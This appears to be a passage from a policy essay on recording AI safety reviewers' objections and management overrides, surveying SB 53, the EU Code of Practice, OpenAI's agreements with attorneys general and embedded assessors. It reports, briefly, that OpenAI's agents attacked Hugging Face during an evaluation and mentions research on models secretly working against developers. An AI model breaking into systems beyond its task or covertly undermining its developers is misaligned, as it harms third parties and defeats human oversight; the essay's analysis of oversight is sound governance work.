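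A log could make reviewers less candid, because people tend to write cautiously when they know others may read their doubts. OpenAI's staff may be even more cautious after the dismissals there in October 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose revealing objectors' names only to an outside supervisor, while naming anyone who overrode a warning. This would help less in a small group, where everyone can guess who objected.

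But a log can also discourage silence. A reviewer with serious doubts will be less comfortable signing an entry that reads "no objections" than saying nothing in a meeting.

Some reviewers might object to everything to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They suggest judging people by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than by how the release turned out. Grading each concern by severity would also help, because a reviewer who marked every concern "severe" would soon stand out.

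Company lawyers will also worry that the log could be used against the company in court. If Larkfield's agent did serious damage one night, the victims' lawyers could use the log to show that the committee had objected to the overnight feature and that the chief executive had written "risk is small". A cautious company might write less, or have its lawyers run the log so that it could claim legal privilege and refuse to hand it over. One person interviewed by Hadley and colleagues complained that audit paperwork is no use when "buried through legal privilege".

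Some of this exposure is desirable, since an executive who has to sign an override has more reason to listen to the objection. A written reason can also protect an executive who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This protection should reassure careful companies more than those that expect to overrule their reviewers often. A fuller log would add less risk where the law already requires some of these records.

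Secrecy is a problem for some of the fields. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

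In a decision log, this overlap mostly affects the evidence and the details of objections, such as how to get past a filter, and hardly affects the counts.

The hardest problem is unrecorded disagreement. A reviewer phones a developer, they agree on a stronger filter, and the log shows a first submission that needed no changes. If the influential body in the earlier example settled three-quarters of its changes by phone, it would log changes in only 10% of reviews, and its log would look the same as the weak body's. Forbidding these conversations would be a mistake, since early advice is often the most useful.

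The company could instead start the log with the first draft a reviewer sees. The American surveillance court's newer statistics do roughly this by counting changes to proposed applications. An auditor could also interview staff each year, asking reviewers whether they had dropped a serious concern and developers whether they had changed anything to satisfy a reviewer. These people would know, though their memories would be imperfect.

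Interviews would also help catch cases where a well-kept log doesn't reflect what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures but failed to patch known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017.

### Who should see the log

| Option | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every objection and the company's response | Exposes secrets and discourages candour |
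| Delayed publication | The same, some years later | Too late to affect the release |
| Published totals | How often reviewers objected and the company complied | Easy to pad, and hard to check |
| Confidential inspection | An inspector's conclusions | Depends on the inspector's independence |

Full publication would let anyone check the company's claims, but no large AI company is likely to agree to it. Even boards that publish something tend to keep their discussions private. Schuett and colleagues note that Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, circulates minutes to its members within a week but doesn't release them, although it has let reporters into some meetings.

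After a two-year delay, many technical details would be out of date, so publishing them would be less risky. By then, however, the company may have replaced the model several times, and the executive who overrode the reviewers may have left. Delayed publication is therefore better suited to judging a safety body over many years than to protecting the public from a particular release. The company should set the length of the delay in advance, or it will be tempted to extend it for embarrassing entries.

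Companies could publish totals every year without revealing many secrets. A company with only three major releases would still reveal something by publishing "one override", because people would guess which release it was. A bigger weakness is that outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes behind the totals were material.

Confidential inspection could solve that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that meaningful assurance requires access to non-public information, and that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that general auditors read governance documents on the company's ordinary systems, while technical specialists study the most sensitive material in secure rooms from which they can't copy anything. Auditors with access to unredacted committee minutes could check whether any deployment went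 ahead despite an unresolved objection.

The public would then have to trust the inspectors, whom the company may have chosen. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent security expert decide what to withhold. The public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and whether there was any material disagreement.

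The best compromise is probably for the company to publish totals every year and let an inspector who has read the whole log confirm them. The company should publish overrides in more detail after a delay, because they should be rare and they reveal the most about management.

### The smallest useful set of figures

Six counts a year would be enough to estimate *u*, *d* and *h*, and none of them is a count of vetoes. Suppose a company published these:

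- releases and internal deployments that needed review: 24
- those that the safety body reviewed: 20
- reviews in which it made a material objection: 6
- objections that the company obeyed in full: 5
- planted faults that testers submitted separately: 12
- planted faults that the reviewers caught: 9

The reviewers caught 9 of 12 planted faults, so *d* is about 75%. The company obeyed 5 of 6 objections, so *h* is about 83%. Reviewers objected in 30% of reviews, and since they catch only about three-quarters of faults, *u* is about 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%. On these figures, 8 of the 20 reviewed submissions arrived with a serious fault and the reviewers objected to 6 of them. The company released 3 faulty models, 2 that the reviewers missed and 1 that they had objected to. These estimates don't cover the 4 releases that skipped review.

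This calculation assumes that the objections were justified and that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real faults, 12 submissions were faulty and the company released 7 of them. The hold rate is also uncertain, since obeying 5 of 6 objections is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Companies should therefore publish counts instead of percentages, so that outsiders can combine several years of data.

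## What laws and agreements now require companies to record

As of December 2026, no law or agreement covering AI companies appears to require them to count safety objections or overrides. Several require a company to describe how it reviews a model before release, but the description need not show how often reviewers objected or whether management listened.

The important questions about each rule are whether a company must record an objection, whether it must record an override, who can read the record, and what happens to a company that doesn't have one.

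### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

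The framework has to describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It also has to describe the governance that makes sure the company follows these procedures. The law does not require the company to report what that governance did, so a company could write that a committee reviews every model and never disclose that the committee had objected to one.

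Of SB 53's requirements, the transparency report comes closest to recording individual decisions. A company must publish it by the time it releases a new model, and it must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps the company took under its framework. An objection might count as one of those steps, but the company writes the summary and could easily leave the objection out.

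A company must issue a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. If only its own staff use a model, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. The state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries. If companies keep their best models in-house, as some were considering in November, the public may learn very little about how anyone reviewed them.

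Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the coding agent, were large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its chief executive launched the overnight feature over the safety committee's objection. If Larkfield's framework lets her make the final decision, she complied with it, and the law doesn't require her to record the override. In August, the sales department gave a customer a version without the filter and skipped the required review. If the framework promised that review, Larkfield broke the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

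SB 53 therefore allows a penalty when a company bypasses its safety committee, but not when it overrides the committee's decision. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he would first have to find out what the sales department did. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties. At OpenAI, even the bypass might be legal, because the company's rules let management decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

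The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield could not announce that its committee had approved the overnight feature, but it could launch the feature without mentioning the committee.

SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more to preserve objections. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many people who review models. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

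If management overrode a reviewer's objection, the reviewer could use this channel to make sure the directors heard about it. But most objections would fall short of the threshold. For example, a filter that fails in Portuguese may deserve a month's delay even though it doesn't threaten 50 lives.

The protection against retaliation is also limited to disclosures made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate the problem. It doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators, although contact with outsiders was central to OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

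Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law (SB 53) against ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the law "foundational but limited". That seems fair, because SB 53 makes it harder for a company to have no procedure or to ignore one it has published, but outsiders still learn little about a safety body that follows its procedure and is always overruled.

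### How OpenAI describes its decisions

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires. In the framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but the framework doesn't specify who approves it.

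The section on allocating responsibility mostly names legal entities and leaves the details of deployment decisions to the appendix of the older Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards, while in the newer document the SAG mainly supplies recommendations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever was left out. A court might decide that the reference to the appendix brings the older framework's rules on the SAG under the law, but none seems to have considered the question.

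Keeping legal duties and voluntary practices in separate documents is a reasonable way to organise a company's rules, but it probably makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

SB 53 gives every company a reason to keep its framework vague, because the attorney general can sue over any specific promise it breaks. But a company that wanted outsiders to trust its safety body could use the same provision to make its commitments enforceable. If OpenAI added a sentence to its framework promising to record every override with written reasons, failing to do so would be a violation under existing law.

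OpenAI is more specific about changes to the framework itself. Its legal department oversees updates, and material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the directors of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders will be able to see when it changes the framework more easily than how it applies the framework to a model.

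### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a fuller account of decisions than SB 53 does. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision.

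The Code doesn't specifically require companies to report objections or overrides, so a company could describe the steps of its procedure without mentioning that anyone disagreed. However, an honest description of a decision in which management overruled its safety committee ought to mention the committee.

The AI Office can read the report, but the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary. The AI Act allows much larger penalties than California's law. Fines for breaching the Act's rules on these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million. But a regulator would struggle to fine a company for omitting an objection that the Code doesn't clearly require it to include.

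New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It mainly covers published frameworks and incidents, so it seems unlikely to produce a record of objections.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a safety committee's minutes might find overrides that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. But if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, the audit would not flag an override that the framework allows. California's 2026 laws on auditors could make audit conclusions more trustworthy, but auditors would still need records to examine.

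### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the plan, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return.

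On paper, the agreement gives the SSC more power than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below OpenAI's danger thresholds. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract and notify him before materially changing the committee's authority.

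The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to tell the attorney general when the committee uses this authority. It also doesn't require anyone to record the committee's objections or cases in which the company ignored them. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives any safety information that goes to that board. If management rejected the SAG's advice without telling the board, the chair wouldn't learn of it through this right alone.

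Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must provide timely information about its operations. The attorney general's staff could use these meetings to ask how often the committee has objected. The agreement doesn't set a fine for refusing to answer, but either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

OpenAI must also report publicly every year on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked it to include in the report when and how the SSC required safeguards or delayed a model. The agreement doesn't specify that detail, so OpenAI could comply with a report that barely mentions the committee. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its first report yet.

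Delaware's terms are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists requirements for advance notice of significant governance changes and for at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, OpenAI met the director requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

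Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has partly answered the question he declined to answer in November 2025. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, where he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company hadn't pushed back.

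This is the best public evidence that an AI company's safety body has used a veto. If OpenAI obeyed both requests, as Kolter's account implies, they fit the definition of a veto. The public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or whether management had wanted to launch on time. With only two objections, both obeyed, the true hold rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 100%. Kolter was also describing his own committee, though under oath.

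The testimony came from a private lawsuit over other matters. The agreement would not have required OpenAI to publish the number. Kolter's disclosure of it does not appear to have exposed a secret about any model, which weakens the case for keeping such counts confidential.

The committee may also lack people to keep a good record. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about this, so the SSC could probably get its own secretary if that board wanted.

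### What California's lawsuit may uncover

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September. His office said the full extent of such incidents was unknown because OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

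OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Some of what it published is unusually candid. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's disclosure that its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". A log should contain dated decisions like this one, but OpenAI disclosed it only after its agents had broken into another company.

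The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint may still rely on SB 53, because unfair competition claims can be based on breaches of other laws. Attorney General Bonta already had a subpoena and an agreement entitling him to regular meetings, but said he still didn't know how far the problem went.

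### The White House accord and the embedded assessors

In late September 2026, executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The accord also calls for internal controls and a board committee. OpenAI already had such a committee, the SSC, so that provision may change little there.

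The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept no record of objections would face no legal penalty under it. An auditor could ask for such a record and criticise a company that didn't have one, but only if the company agreed to give the auditor access.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had made a more ambitious promise to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published soon afterwards, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Such reports could have partly replaced a published decision log.

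OpenAI announced its first four assessors on the day California sued it, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It says they get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is real access, and three of the four groups will examine questions that a safety body would care about:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
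- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will examine the quality of the company's alignment tests.

The fourth, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. The four come closest to release decisions in a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect those decisions, so it might show whether a bad result ever stopped a launch.

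Assessors' access to employees is also restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors couldn't read OpenAI staff's Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

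Under Apollo's terms, its on-site team could learn of an override and still be unable to publish it. Suppose an engineer tells the team that management launched a model against the SAG's advice. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn that the refusal concerned an override.

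OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company has the final say over much of its scope. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) This is a strong objection to treating these assessments as audits, but it matters less for technical questions, where a group like Apollo can run its own tests on a model and publish the results.

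Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the announcement, warned that such work may not accomplish much if the findings carry "little weight in actual decisions". Like the SAG, the assessors can object, but somebody else decides, and the published terms don't require OpenAI to record what it did with their advice.

### The gaps that remain

| Instrument | Must an objection be recorded? | Must an override be recorded? | Who can read what exists | If the record is missing |
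|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | The public sees the framework and release reports; a state office sees summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, but only for documents the law requires |
| EU Code of Practice | Not specifically | Not specifically | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| Attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI | No | No | The attorneys general, if they ask; the public gets an annual report on the mission | California can go to court |
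| White House accord | No known duty | No known duty | Auditors, as far as the company allows | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | No known duty | No known duty | The assessors, within an agreed scope | An assessor can mention it publicly |

The table leaves out New York, Illinois and California's laws on auditors, whose main effects begin after 2026.

Regulators can require more documents than they could two years ago, but most of these documents describe a company's procedures or its models. Companies are largely free to choose what they disclose about events between the test results and the launch. The EU comes closest to asking for this information, but the office that receives companies' answers doesn't have to publish them.

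The laws also do little to make companies preserve records. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but a company could delete committee minutes and the first version of a model that developers submitted and still comply with that rule.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of strengthening SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Audits would help most if the law also specified which records companies must keep for the auditors.

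Until then, lawsuits may reveal more than the disclosure laws. In its case against OpenAI, California can ask for the SAG's files and question its members under oath. If the members settled a disagreement by phone, though, there will be no file, and the state will have to rely on what they remember.
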